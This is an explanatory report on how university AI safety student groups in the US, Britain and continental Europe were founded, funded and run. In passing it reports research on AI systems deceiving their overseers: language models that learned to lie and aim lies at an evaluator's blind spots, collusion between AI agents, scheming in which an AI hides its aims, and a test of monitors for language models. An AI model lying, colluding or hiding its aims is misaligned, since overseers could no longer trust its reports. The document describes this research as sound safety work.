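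The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) kept a smaller research track for its own students. Its *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) listed five projects that generally required at least eight to ten hours a week. The organisers read the applications first and sent each one to no more than about two mentors, who made the final choice. The organisers therefore did more of the screening than in 2023, and fewer mentors had to review students who applied to every project.

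The group has since added policy work. Its autumn 2025 policy fellowship used a syllabus from Harvard's group, and in early 2026 it held a national hackathon on US AI policy. According to the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students' *BASIS Policy Hackathon*, the first round was online and lasted ten days, and the finalists met in Berkeley at the end of February. The group's current membership is unclear, but running a national competition suggests it has more than a handful of active organisers.

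### Parent groups, staff time, space and nearby researchers

| | Stanford | Harvard | MIT | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Spring 2022 | Spring 2022 | Autumn 2022 | Autumn 2022 |
| Parent group | Stanford EA, then SERI | CBAI from December 2022 | CBAI from December 2022 | None named |
| Early staff time | Plan based on 10 hours a week per organiser | Over a dozen organisers at more than 10 hours a week, shared with MIT | Shared with Harvard | Mostly one organiser for SPAR |
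| Space | Coworking sessions | Office from autumn 2022 | Classrooms in 2022, an office now | No office mentioned |
| Nearby researchers | SERI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety | PhD students and professional researchers as facilitators | The same, with Max Tegmark as advisor | CHAI, other research organisations in the area, and Stuart Russell as advisor |
| Latest size | Over 100 core members (2023) | 35 members, some from MIT (2023) | Over 300 active members, or 127 on the club register (2026) | 38 SPAR participants, 17 from Berkeley (2023) |

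Harvard and MIT had by far the most organiser time. More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, and several worked nearly full-time. Together they provided at least 120 hours a week, three times what the four organisers in Mukobi's Stanford example would have provided. The Harvard and MIT organisers warned that smaller groups couldn't copy this and suggested getting one or two programmes right before adding more.

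Their offices also cost more than a student club could normally raise. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since become Coefficient Giving, gave CBAI $151,678 to lease Harvard's. In December 2023 it recommended another $612,470 for the MIT group's office and running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023). The group with the largest published membership in 2026 has had this kind of support, which may have helped it grow, but its growth may also have attracted the money. The Harvard and MIT groups had already recruited their 130 fellows when CBAI began hiring.

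Berkeley had much less staff time in its first year, but it had the advantage of the people nearby, both at the university and at outside organisations. Stuart Russell directs the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical AI safety centre. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) places CHAI within Berkeley's main AI laboratory. Only two of the 11 projects on SPAR's published list had supervisors from CHAI. Five had supervisors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and the other four had supervisors from European institutions who were also connected to MATS.

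The Boston groups bring in many such people from elsewhere. Guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic came to their 2022 retreats, and the workshops now have room for about 50 guests a year. Weekend visitors can give advice and make introductions, but they can't easily supervise a student all term.

Groups without researchers nearby have a harder time deciding whether to run research projects. A student who had just helped start a group at the University of Southern California asked the Harvard and MIT organisers whether to do so without experienced mentors. One organiser advised against it, arguing that students who choose their own problems without guidance rarely learn much, and that a frustrating project can put them off AI safety altogether. The organiser thought teaching them machine learning would be nearly as valuable and much easier to do well.

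## Founding and growth at Oxford, Cambridge and other British universities

Oxford and Cambridge each gained an AI safety group in 2022. Oxford's started inside a student AI society, and a student still led its successor in 2025–26. Cambridge's, by contrast, has paid directors, and by 2026 it was advertising its research programme at American universities. Groups elsewhere in Britain are much smaller and mostly depend on a few student organisers.

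### Oxford's first group

Oxford's first AI safety group, the OxAI Safety Hub, started in January 2022 as part of the university's Artificial Intelligence Society (OxAI) rather than through an EA group. Its founders reported that September, in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, that this had worked well. They wrote that advertising to people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach about EA or longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the interests of future generations. They also found it surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without mentioning EA or longtermism. They give no figures for the earlier outreach, but Stanford's organisers noticed much the same thing in spring 2022.

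The group's nine speaker events drew between 24 and 73 people. Michael Chen's *AI Safety University Groups* (2022) reports that about 70 people came to the first talk, so attendance probably never grew much after that. According to the founders' surveys, an average of 69% of attendees had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The founders thought much of the value came from the friendly socials afterwards, because most of the audience stayed for them.

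The group also ran AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), the reading course from Cambridge. It attracted 65 sign-ups across 11 cohorts, about six per cohort, and 57% of them had a STEM background. The course drew a less technical audience than the talks, although the group's aim at the time was to get more technical people into AI safety research. The founders' summary doesn't give the number who finished.

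The most direct evidence that the group changed anyone's plans is limited. At least two participants in that summer's MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp at the research organisation Redwood Research, had not heard of AI safety or EA before attending the group's events in the spring.

### The Labs model

The group also started "Labs", a scheme in which a small team of students does research and an experienced researcher supervises them for about an hour a week. The founders thought that needing so little of an expert's time would be especially useful if a lack of mentors was holding the field back. Labs was one of the models for Berkeley's SPAR.

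By summer 2023, an organisation called AI Safety Hub was managing the Labs projects. AI Safety Hub (2023) names five supervisors and 22 participants for that summer's round, with the participants working part-time or full-time for 12 weeks. If each supervisor still gave an hour a week, the round used about 60 hours of expert time. The participants worked for free because AI Safety Hub was short of money.

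One team trained language models using rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes. The models learned to lie, and the larger ones learned to aim their lies at the cases the evaluator got wrong. Another team formally defined collusion between AI agents and tested ways to discourage it.

Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted papers from three of the five teams, and the other two had papers under review. Workshops are usually less selective than the main conference, but this is still a good result for 12 weeks. The mentored projects at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022 produced much less, but they ran during term, so the summer timetable may explain as much of the difference as the Labs model does.

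The founders of the Oxford group no longer fully endorse the model they published. They added a note to the top of their post saying that their objectives and thinking had changed significantly, and they made the longer document behind it private. When they first posted it, they were already reconsidering the aim of increasing the number and quality of technical people in AI safety research. They also worried that recruiting people "interested in AI" made the group's thinking less varied. They didn't say in the note which recommendations they rejected, but Labs was probably not one of them, since it continued and grew.

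### How Labs moved to London

The OxAI Safety Hub, Oxford's student group, was separate from AI Safety Hub, a new organisation led by Julia Karbing that aimed to build up the field more widely and in 2022 was offering help to organisers at other universities. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $203,959 to get AI Safety Hub started and pay contractors, and gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 for the student group. The student group's founders listed an AI Safety Hub email address as their contact, which suggests that the two were closely connected.

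AI Safety Hub received another £37,359 for Labs, which Open Philanthropy described as a programme to match students with mentors. The programme then moved to London and became London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, which for a while advertised itself as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs". By October 2024 it was a project of Arcadia Impact, a London charity, judging by the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*. AI Safety Hub itself seems to have disappeared from public view after the programme was renamed.

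The Oxford founders' programme has kept the small teams and the single supervisor, but it is no longer a student activity. It now runs outside Oxford as LASR Labs, with professional staff and much more money. LASR Labs is offering participants £15,000 each for living costs in its next round, which runs full-time for 13 weeks from January 2027. They spend the first week comparing possible projects and the other 12 writing a paper. Past participants range from undergraduates to engineers who had spent a decade at Google.

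### The Oxford AI Safety Initiative

AI safety work also continued inside the Oxford society, where a safety and governance team ran it by 2024. This team was probably what remained of the 2022 group, though the organisers' history starts with the team. The team broke away in summer 2024 and became the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI, pronounced "oh-ay-see"). OAISI names Gracie Green and Nick Marsh, a computer science and philosophy student, as its co-founders.

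The new body's organisers argued that Oxford needed an organisation specifically for research and education in AI safety, and that many capable people there had not yet come across the field. They don't explain why a team within the AI society couldn't do this. The society did not give up the subject entirely, since Oxford SU, the students' union, still listed a Safety and Governance Lead among the society's officers in 2025. Unlike Stanford's group, Oxford's had no EA label to drop, so its organisers must have had another reason for wanting independence.

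The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) supports both governance and technical work, whereas the 2022 group was purely technical. In early 2025 OAISI ran a six-week introductory fellowship in groups of five to eight people, according to its *OAISI AI Safety Fellowship HT25*. Fellows met for two hours a week and did all the reading during the sessions. They spent the first three weeks on the fundamentals. Those whom the organisers accepted for the second half then chose a technical or a governance track.

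More experienced people could go to a Monday dinner where researchers discussed new technical work. On Thursdays the Oxford AI Safety Initiative booked space in the computer science department from 5 to 9 pm and supplied pizza and project ideas to anyone who wanted to work on something. The spring 2026 calendar also had pub socials, picnics, and drop-in sessions for help with applications to summer programmes.

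The group's most intensive programme is the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx), a free two-week course. According to Oxford AI Safety Initiative's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), the fourth round was due to start on 28 June 2026. Participants follow a shortened version of ARENA, a well-known course in the engineering skills that safety research requires. They have lectures in the morning and program in pairs in the afternoon, building a small version of GPT-2 from scratch and reproducing a paper or two. Applicants need basic linear algebra and Python and some knowledge of AI safety, but they don't have to be at Oxford. The organisers planned a parallel stream for people interested in communication, grant-making or starting organisations, but dropped it.

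The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) no longer singles out undergraduates in its statement of aims, as it did in an early version. Its leadership has also shifted away from undergraduates. The president in 2024–25 was a second-year undergraduate, and the next was a master's student in economics. *Meet OAISI’s Executive Committee* also lists a doctoral student, a recent graduate and a programme manager who had studied in Canada. The recent graduate, Louis Thomson, had been on the Labs team that studied lying in language models. OAISI also has access to a shared office, for which Good Ventures records two grants totalling £23,575.

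### Cambridge's staffed hub

People in Cambridge had been teaching AI safety internationally since 2021, but the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) was founded only in September 2022. In its first year, CAISH ran introductory reading groups, supervised group research and two machine learning bootcamps, according to its recruitment notice (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2023). Hannah Erlebach, the only full-time organiser, ran these programmes until summer 2023 and then advertised for a successor.

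The hub most likely grew out of EA Cambridge, the EA chapter behind the reading course. The notice doesn't mention a parent group, but Open Philanthropy recommended £21,200 to Cambridge Effective Altruism for "Cambridge AI Safety Labs", a programme to pair students with experienced supervisors, which sounds very much like the hub's first research programme. Oxford also used the names "Hub" and "Labs", so the Cambridge organisers may have borrowed the model as well.

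CAISH is an unusual mixture of student society and small charity. It has a page on the students' union's website and runs courses for Cambridge students, but its members also include professionals and full-time researchers at the university. A grant of £164,884 covered salaries, events and retreats, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs*.

By early 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub had co-directors. One of them, Harrison, used *What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge* to advertise for another full-time leader, at about £45,000 to £56,000 a year. The employer would be Meridian Impact, a community interest company (a British legal form for social enterprises) that also handles some of the hub's administration. The job would initially last until June, though Harrison thought an extension very likely. That July the hub was also hiring a programme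 manager, who would work in a building with more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders, some of them in other fields such as biosecurity.

Harrison argued in a job advert that organisers often shape the field more than individual researchers do, partly because they choose which researchers become mentors. A job advert is likely to flatter the job, but the point about mentors is fair, because a few employees at Cambridge make choices that affect what dozens of newcomers work on.

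### The Fast Track course

Cambridge has its own introductory course, the Fast Track, which lasts six weeks and takes three to five hours a week. In the 2025 version, participants had to attend between one and three workshops on the core ideas and complete assignments satisfactorily to reach the second stage. They then chose from lectures and workshops, some involving Python programming and others about policy, and had to attend at least four to finish.

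Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* invited applications from students, academics, civil servants and software engineers. Applicants didn't need a background in AI, though having one helped for the technical track. All the workshops took place in Cambridge, and the organisers offered to consider travel costs for people coming from London.

Oxford's fellowship similarly cuts some participants halfway through. American groups also lose participants, but mostly because people stop coming. A planned cut at least lets organisers concentrate on those who do the work. Neither British group has published completion rates, so it is hard to tell whether the cut makes people more committed or just removes those who would have left anyway.

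### The MARS research programme

CAISH's largest programme is MARS, in which small teams work on a research project under an experienced mentor. Applicants first fill in a form. In the programme's third round, the organisers could then set a coding test, written assignment or interview before mentors chose their teams. In the fourth, applicants who passed the first stage had a week to apply separately to each mentor they wanted, and each application could take two hours, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*.

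*MARS V*, a listing on the outside events site Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, describes the 2026 round as two to four weeks of preparation, one week together in July, and eight to ten weeks of remote work. Participants could expect to spend eight to 15 or more hours a week on their project. Each team had help from a research manager and at least $2,000 for computing, a good deal more support than Labs offered in 2023. Like Labs, MARS doesn't pay its participants, but CAISH covers their flights, visas, meals and accommodation for the week in England.

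MARS has also expanded its recruitment beyond Cambridge. For its second round, which began in January 2025, it sought people in the UK and Europe who could spare about eight hours a week (*MARS 2.0 Application*). In April 2026 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub invited computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana to apply (*Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers*, 2026), and it sent a similar invitation to economics students at Columbia in New York. The "RS" in MARS, which stood for "Research Students" in 2025, now comes from "Researchers".

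The hub promised more than 20 projects for 2026. In one, participants would test whether language models can predict facts about their own internal workings, such as which layer a particular neuron is in. In another, with a mentor from Redwood Research, they would study when a powerful but untrusted AI system should hand a task to one that its developers trust. The invitation to economists included a project on measuring risk aversion.

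Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) announced in an invitation to Oxford's mathematicians that the July week would take place in Oxford, "despite 'Cambridge' in our name". The invitation that Purdue posted six days later still gave the location as Cambridge. Both could be right, since there were two possible weeks, or one of the invitations may have been out of date.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub said participants in earlier rounds had published at NeurIPS and other major conferences by 2025. It didn't say how many had published or how many people had taken part. It is also unclear how many places go to Cambridge students, who now compete with applicants from much further away.

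### Durham, Bristol, Nottingham and Edinburgh

Durham's group is probably more typical of those at British universities. In 2024 the students' union had a group, AI Safety Durham, which planned weekly discussions based on either an alignment or a governance course, depending on demand. The later Durham AI Safety Initiative has four student organisers, two of whom also serve as treasurer and secretary. It also lists two PhD researchers on the team, one in interpretability and one in law.

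Beginners at Durham can attend introductory seminars, where an organiser gives a presentation with long breaks for questions. Topics have included testing AI models for dangerous abilities and the rivalry between the United States and China. The PhD students lead more detailed reading groups on their own specialities. The organisers save work by joining bigger events. For example, they provided a local venue for a global hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation. The venue was open only to Durham students, the opposite of the policy at Cambridge.

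The group reports that members have published at leading AI and law conferences and taken part in MATS, but it gives no numbers. The team includes two PhD researchers, so some of these members may have been doing such work already.

Bristol and Nottingham have even fewer named organisers. Bristol lists one, and has separate core, technical and policy reading groups. Nottingham lists two, one for its technical fellowship and one for its governance fellowship, which had a new syllabus for spring 2026. Both groups take their material from ARENA and from BlueDot Impact's courses, which lets one or two students offer a respectable programme without designing it themselves. NAISI's *Nottingham’s Student-Run AI Safety Group* and BAISC's *University of Bristol’s Student-Run AI Safety Group* have the same headings and almost the same acknowledgements, so one group probably copied the other or both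 used the same template.

Neither group was in the AISafety.com directory in March 2026. Adding them to the four British groups listed there gives at least six.

AI Safety Hub Edinburgh serves the surrounding area as well as the university. It holds a discussion every Tuesday evening and has run an introductory fellowship using BlueDot's alignment course. Its guest speakers have included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. The group listed 13 talks in 2023, but only one between December 2023 and late September 2025. Four more followed within a month. The organisers may have held other events without recording them, but the gap suggests that activity at a small group can drop for more than a year and then recover.

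### London

London has plenty of students and AI researchers, but its university groups have struggled to find organisers. In early 2022, Imperial College's EA chapter ran a weekly paper discussion for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and PhD students in computing. It gave away more than 100 books, and 11 members spent a retreat working on entries for an alignment contest. Francis Rhys Ward, the PhD student in charge, also lectured on long-term AI risk in an Imperial course and later supervised the Labs team that studied lying.

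Since then, paid staff have taken on much of the work. Arcadia Impact, the charity that now runs LASR Labs, began by supporting EA groups at Imperial, University College London, King's College London and the London School of Economics. In early 2024 it wrote that these groups had long lacked consistent organisers compared with groups at similar universities, although the four universities had over 114,000 students between them. More than 200 people had applied to the groups' reading courses in about a year. That figure covers every cause the groups deal with, so it doesn't show how many applicants wanted to study AI.

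Arcadia's AI safety project, Safe AI London, is for people anywhere in the city. The charity also runs Impact Research Groups, in which students spend an autumn weekend together and then seven weeks on a research project, which they can do mostly remotely. A student in London can therefore do a lot without an AI safety group at their own university, which makes London hard to fit into any count of groups.

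### Terms, degrees and paid staff

The university calendar may not explain the differences between British and American groups. Oxford and Cambridge have eight-week terms, while an American semester lasts about 15 weeks. Oxford's fellowship and Cambridge's Fast Track are both six weeks long, and Oxford's began in the second week of term, so it would have finished with only a week to spare. But the organisers don't give the length of term as their reason, and MIT's fellowship is only two weeks longer despite the longer semester. Most other British universities also have longer terms than Oxford and Cambridge.

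The long summer break has a clearer effect. Oxford holds its bootcamp soon after the summer term ends, and the third and fifth rounds of MARS began in July. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative also invites people who discover AI safety at the start of the vacation to get in touch for help preparing for the autumn. Many American students also use their long summers for research, but Oxford and Cambridge differ in running substantial summer programmes of their own.

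One-year master's degrees are common in Britain and could make it harder for groups to keep organisers, though none of the British groups has published evidence of this. A student who arrives in October and takes an introductory course may have only two terms left to help run the group. Arcadia doesn't say why London's groups lacked organisers. Oxford's 2025–26 president was on a two-year master's and had already spent a year on the committee. Three-year undergraduate degrees, a year shorter than the American norm, might matter just as much. Oxford's 2024–25 president was in the second year of one and had moved to an advisory role by the third.

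The use of non-student staff is much better documented. Oxford and Cambridge had full-time help from graduates in 2022, and Cambridge and London now depend heavily on paid employees. These staff can spend months recruiting mentors and arranging visas, which would be very difficult for a student with exams. MARS could hardly run in its present form without them.

Even so, the difference between the two countries has exceptions. Durham, Bristol and Nottingham name no paid staff, while CBAI's employees support the student groups at Harvard and MIT. At CAISH, though, paid staff run the group itself, so when one employee left in 2023, the hub had to look for a new leader.

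## Founding and growth at ETH Zurich and elsewhere in continental Europe

AI safety groups in continental Europe often serve a whole city or country instead of one university. Zurich's main group draws students from two universities and engineers from the city's technology companies. In France, members of a national nonprofit taught courses at universities and later set up a research and policy centre in Paris. The Netherlands and Germany have both student clubs like those common in the United States and city groups run by volunteers.

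### From reading group to city organisation in Zurich

Zurich AI Safety started as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment and, by its own account, began to organise talks, social gatherings and courses in 2022. The reading group could therefore be as old as the first groups at Oxford, Harvard and Stanford, or older, but its exact start date and founders are unclear.

It is also unclear whether the group was ever a student club at ETH Zurich, the city's technical university. *AI Safety Intro Evening* reports that 53 people attended an introductory evening in ETH's main building, and that the organisers called themselves "a group of students". The event is undated, but the organisers still called their course AGI Safety Fundamentals, which suggests the evening took place in one of the group's first years. On the EA movement's forum, the Zürich AI Alignment Group described itself as a mix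 of students, researchers and professionals. Students were clearly prominent early on, but people with jobs either belonged from the start or joined soon afterwards.

By early 2026 seven volunteers ran the group. It recruits at both ETH and the University of Zurich, but its closest ties seem to be with EA Switzerland, the national effective altruism organisation. EA Switzerland gives the group's members individual career support, lists its talks on a shared events calendar and works from the same shared office. In its 2024 strategy, EA Switzerland planned to devote 40% of its community-building effort to particular causes, including the country's AI safety groups, and the rest to EA ideas in general. Zurich's organisers have dropped the EA label, as Stanford's did, but they still depend on EA Switzerland for some services.

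The group now wants to become a professional organisation. Early in 2026 it advertised for a full-time director at 75,000 Swiss francs a year, with funding for 14 months from May. The director would advise students and experienced staff at Google, IBM and Microsoft, and would look for ways to contribute to the AI summit that Geneva is due to host in 2027. The group prefers candidates with several years of professional experience, since a recent graduate might struggle to give career advice to a senior engineer.

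### Zurich's course, reading group and talks

The Zurich group's organisers have offered an introductory course every semester. The paper reading group is for people who know the basics. Its organisers recommend some machine learning experience and suggest that anyone who has finished the course, or a similar one, is ready to join.

Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* has good attendance for such a specialised event. It drew 23 people when Alex Lloyd presented a paper on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. Lloyd had co-written the paper with colleagues at Apollo Research. Another session drew 12 people and covered subliminal learning, the finding that one language model can pass traits to another through apparently unrelated data. By comparison, Georgia Tech's reading group for graduate students gets about eight. Two sessions are too few for a reliable average, though,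 and having an author present probably increased attendance at the first.

The group's largest regular events are its AI Futures talks. On the events site Luma, more than 65 people had signed up for one about forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, and more than 70 for another, "Navigating the Future", which also had a waiting list. Attendance was probably lower, since some people who register for free events usually don't come.

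The group also holds open meetups for anyone who wants to talk. The Luma calendar showed only a handful of sign-ups for one in 2026, but this is weak evidence of attendance, because at the same time it showed fewer than 25 for "Navigating the Future", which later filled up. The organisers planned a weekend retreat for July 2026 at a youth hostel in Richterswil, outside the city.

### The Zurich AI Safety Day

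On 27 September 2025 the group held a ten-hour conference at ETH with BlueDot Impact, which runs the reading course from Cambridge. The idea came up in one of BlueDot's discussion groups, and Open Philanthropy paid for the event. More than 350 people applied and over 200 attended, according to *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*, an account by one of the organisers. The conference offered 14 talks and workshops, and more than 20 organisations had stands, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

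The organisers wanted to attract experienced people as well as students, and thought that calling the event an AI safety conference would bring in more people who worked on AI than calling it an effective altruism one. BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day*, the public invitation, also addressed founders, policy professionals and Swiss AI companies. The organisers aimed for 40% of participants to be new to the field, and 36.5% were. Early-career professionals were the largest category, at about a quarter of participants, and the audience was much older than at a typical campus group's launch event.

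The 85 people who answered the organisers' survey rated the day 4.63 out of 5 on average, and 80% of them said they had decided on concrete next steps. Only 34% of those asked responded, and people who enjoyed a conference are more likely to do so. But even if nobody else left with a plan, the 68 respondents who said they had one make up more than a quarter of those asked. The organisers haven't published a follow-up on whether respondents carried out their plans.

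The organisers' grant was confirmed only a month before the conference. They managed to organise it in time partly because a recognised student organisation could reserve ETH's rooms, mostly for free, before the money arrived. They also invited journalists and politicians, but none took part.

A larger version, the Swiss AI Safety Days, was scheduled for 7 and 8 November 2026 at ETH. In *Save the date*, Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann (2026) expected more than 300 participants and 30 organisations, and wrote that organisers elsewhere in Europe were copying the format.

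### EffiSciences in France

AI safety groups in France did not spread from a single campus group. The nonprofit EffiSciences started in January 2022 to get scientists working on urgent global problems, and its volunteers covered biological risks and climate change as well as AI. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees. EA people were involved here too, including Florent Berthet, who had co-founded and run EA France and became EffiSciences' executive director.

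In their account of the first year, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet report that the AI safety unit reached 700 students, 30 of whom were turning towards careers in AI safety research or in building up the field. That is about 4%. They also list results by activity:

| Activity | Times run | Participants | Result by mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamp | 2 | 36 | 16 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar, an accredited course | 3 | 40 | 5 seeking more training, 2 due to teach the course |
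| One-day version of the seminar | 3 | 45 | None given |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 | About 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Talks for students | Several | About 250 | About 10 still in contact |
| Self-study groups | 4 | 20 | Worked poorly |

The participants in the table add up to about 540. Some of the missing 160 probably came to smaller events or to the four hackathons that EffiSciences hosted for Apart Research. The table also counts some people twice, because most members of the self-study groups had already attended a bootcamp. "Reached" is a loose term that covers both students who heard one talk and those who spent ten days at a camp.

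Dana and colleagues also give a higher figure of 43 "highly engaged" people, whose AI safety work was equivalent to 23 full-time jobs. The 43 seem to include the unit's own founders and volunteers, who have a separate entry in the organisers' estimates. The organisers counted people who were still studying, writing blog posts or leading reading groups, as well as those with internships or policy work. They also tried to count only work that would not have happened without them, though they could only guess which work that was.

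The accredited courses are the most unusual part of the French approach. Students at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA, a leading master's programme in AI, could take the Turing Seminar as part of their degree. It had ten two-hour sessions adapted from the Cambridge reading course and interpretability research. Student clubs in the US and Britain have mostly taught the same material in the evenings, for no credit, although Berkeley's group used its university's system for student-taught classes.

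The seminar drew rather few people into the field. Dana and colleagues blame this partly on a shortage of jobs, because many of the best students wanted an internship in France and couldn't find one in AI safety. They still considered it worthwhile because it gave them standing with the universities. They suggest that anyone who wants to run a similar seminar simply email a few departments.

The organisers' talks rarely led to anything without a one-to-one conversation afterwards. Their self-study groups, which had no set reading or regular mentor, also struggled, and some that met online soon stopped meeting. The organisers had more success with Friday sessions at ENS in Paris, where people attended a talk and discussion, then spent the afternoon or evening working side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 a week.

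### The ML4Good bootcamps

ML4Good, short for Machine Learning for Good, was the first-year programme with the best results. Two teachers took 16 to 20 trainees to a rented house in the countryside for ten days. At first the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day, starting with the basics of PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and working up to building a transformer from scratch. In the evenings they covered the arguments from the Cambridge course and heard from researchers. They finished with more reading and small projects of their own.

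The camp took much of its technical content from MLAB, Redwood Research's bootcamp, but was much cheaper, at about €900 per participant. The organisers made it shorter than MLAB because they thought most of the value came from getting people started, and that a student who discovered that useful work was possible within two years could learn the rest later.

Sixteen of the first 36 camp participants became highly involved, compared with three of about 150 at EffiSciences' own hackathons. The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved. The camps cost €900 a place, or about €2,000 for each such person. This comparison overstates the camps' advantage, because anyone willing to spend ten days at one was probably serious already, and some participants may have heard of the camp at a hackathon or talk. The organisers saw their one-day training as a way to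 find good candidates for the camp.

Participants in the first camp founded the Lausanne AI Alignment group in Switzerland, which held its own camp in February 2023 and planned another for that September. EffiSciences was also helping three organisers set up a camp in Germany. By late 2024, groups in Europe and elsewhere had repeated the camp more than ten times, with some funding from the European Commission's Erasmus+ programme, and a separate organisation was taking it over and planned to run ten a year. CeSIA, the French centre that grew out of EffiSciences' AI work, credits the Brazilian camp of July 2024 with starting or reviving four groups in Latin America. A camp can therefore come before a local group and supply its first members, whereas the Harvard and MIT groups existed before their bootcamp.

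### The French Center for AI Safety

In spring 2024 EffiSciences turned its AI unit into the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety. The centre has given both March and May as the date. EffiSciences remained its legal home at first, so either month could be right, depending on what counts as the start.

CeSIA kept the university courses and took on work that student groups rarely attempt. By the end of the year it had eight employees and three freelancers. They contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, built a test for the software that monitors language models, and advised French YouTubers, including one whose video reached three million views. Officials were easier to interest because France was about to host an international AI summit in February 2025.

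In a funding appeal, CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for its first 12 months, of which it had already raised $150,000. In response, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked whether such a small organisation could handle advocacy, research and teaching at once. Berthet replied that the teaching already ran smoothly and supplied volunteers for everything else, and that CeSIA would drop activities if it had to. This supply of volunteers is a good reason for a policy organisation to keep working with students, even if they are no longer its main audience.

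The appeal lists over 1,000 students reached in two years but only "more than 30" people steered towards careers in AI safety, about the same as after the first year. It would be surprising if another year of courses and camps had added almost nobody. Most likely nobody updated the careers figure, or the organisers did less to follow up former students as they moved into policy.

### Dutch and German clubs and city groups

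The AI Safety Initiative Groningen, in the northern Netherlands, resembles an American campus group. According to its *About us* page, it received its money from an Open Philanthropy scheme for people who run or support university student groups, after a written application and an online interview. The group has offered separate in-person technical and governance courses, timed to start with a university teaching block. Participants who finished received a book and a certificate. Its organisers also gave a talk at the anniversary of the university's AI degree programme.

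AI Safety Amsterdam is affiliated with the University of Amsterdam, but it brings together researchers, students and professionals, and one of its leaders has the title of director. In 2025, Dutch organisers and ENAIS, a network that supports European groups, were looking for someone to found and lead a national organisation called AIS Netherlands. The country already had local clubs by then, whereas France had started with a national organisation.

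AI Safety Berlin shows that a city group can start with few resources. According to gergo's *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (2025), when the group launched in early 2025 its organisers had no funding, worked on it in a personal capacity and were asking for co-organisers. They were open to funding but not seeking it. A city group like this doesn't need a university's permission, but it can't count on free rooms or a new intake of students every autumn.

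Some AI safety activity in Berlin also takes place in groups without "AI safety" in their names, which a search for that phrase would miss. At BLISS Berlin's *BLISS Reading Group*, 17 people came to the first session of a series on technical alignment, which began with OpenAI's paper on training language models with human feedback.

### Why European groups often serve a city

The Swiss evidence doesn't support the idea that students have to organise elsewhere because continental universities have a weaker club culture. The University of Zurich's *Student Organizations* and the *Associations list* of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, each contain well over 100 entries. Zurich's range from a gliding club to a group for research on psychedelics. A long list doesn't prove that the clubs are busy, but students at both universities evidently know how to start one. Neither list has an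 AI safety group, though both include the local EA group.

The rules for recognition may matter more. The University of Zurich requires an association's members to be students or doctoral students at the city's universities, and students must make up most of its board. A group that accepts Google engineers as full members would have trouble meeting the first condition, though the university may not apply it strictly, since its list of recognised associations also includes a childcare foundation. Impulsfabrik, a service of the Zurich students' union, can temporarily sponsor a project whose organisers lack recognition, and the organisers of the Zurich AI Safety Day booked space at ETH through an already recognised student organisation. With these options available, organisers would gain little by registering a separate AI safety club.

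Zurich's job market is a good reason for the organisers to work across the city. EA Switzerland describes its community as mainly professionals, more than 80% of them from abroad, and says people rarely leave Switzerland after settling there. It also complains that companies such as Google and Meta pay so well that engineers from ETH and EPFL are hard to tempt into other work. A city group can keep inviting these people after they graduate, when they become most useful, whereas a campus club would lose them.

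A group's geographic scope may also follow that of the EA organisation it came from. Many campus groups began in a university's EA chapter, but Zurich has had a city-wide EA association since 2016, so a group that formed around it would naturally cover the city too. No organiser gives this as a reason, but it also fits France, where people with experience of a national EA organisation helped to build another national organisation.

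Counting clubs is therefore a risky way to compare Europe with the US. A register like UC San Diego's can identify campus clubs but may miss a group like Zurich's. A club count would also largely or entirely omit EffiSciences in Paris, although its members taught for-credit courses at leading universities and met students every week. Attendance figures, on the other hand, can overstate student participation. Many of the 200 people at the Zurich conference had already left university, and some had travelled from other countries, so attendance there is a poor guide to how many Zurich students take part during an ordinary term.

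## Shared methods in organisers' guides and polls

Organisers of AI safety groups have copied one another's methods since 2022, first from forum posts and later from workshops and shared guides. Most already taught some version of the Cambridge reading course, so they mainly exchanged practical advice on whom to admit, when people should do the reading and what to offer them afterwards. Almost nobody has tested this advice by comparing groups that follow it with groups that don't. But several organisers have since written about which methods they kept and which they gave up, and some of the most popular advice looks weaker after a year or two of use.

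### How the advice travelled

Mukobi credited much of Stanford's 2022 plan to Chen at Georgia Tech and Davies at Harvard. Chen's *AI Safety University Groups*, in turn, described Stanford's plan for coworking sessions where members would set goals and hold one another to them. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, a 2022 post by one of the group's founders, urged other universities to start similar groups and offered templates for emails, slides and a website.

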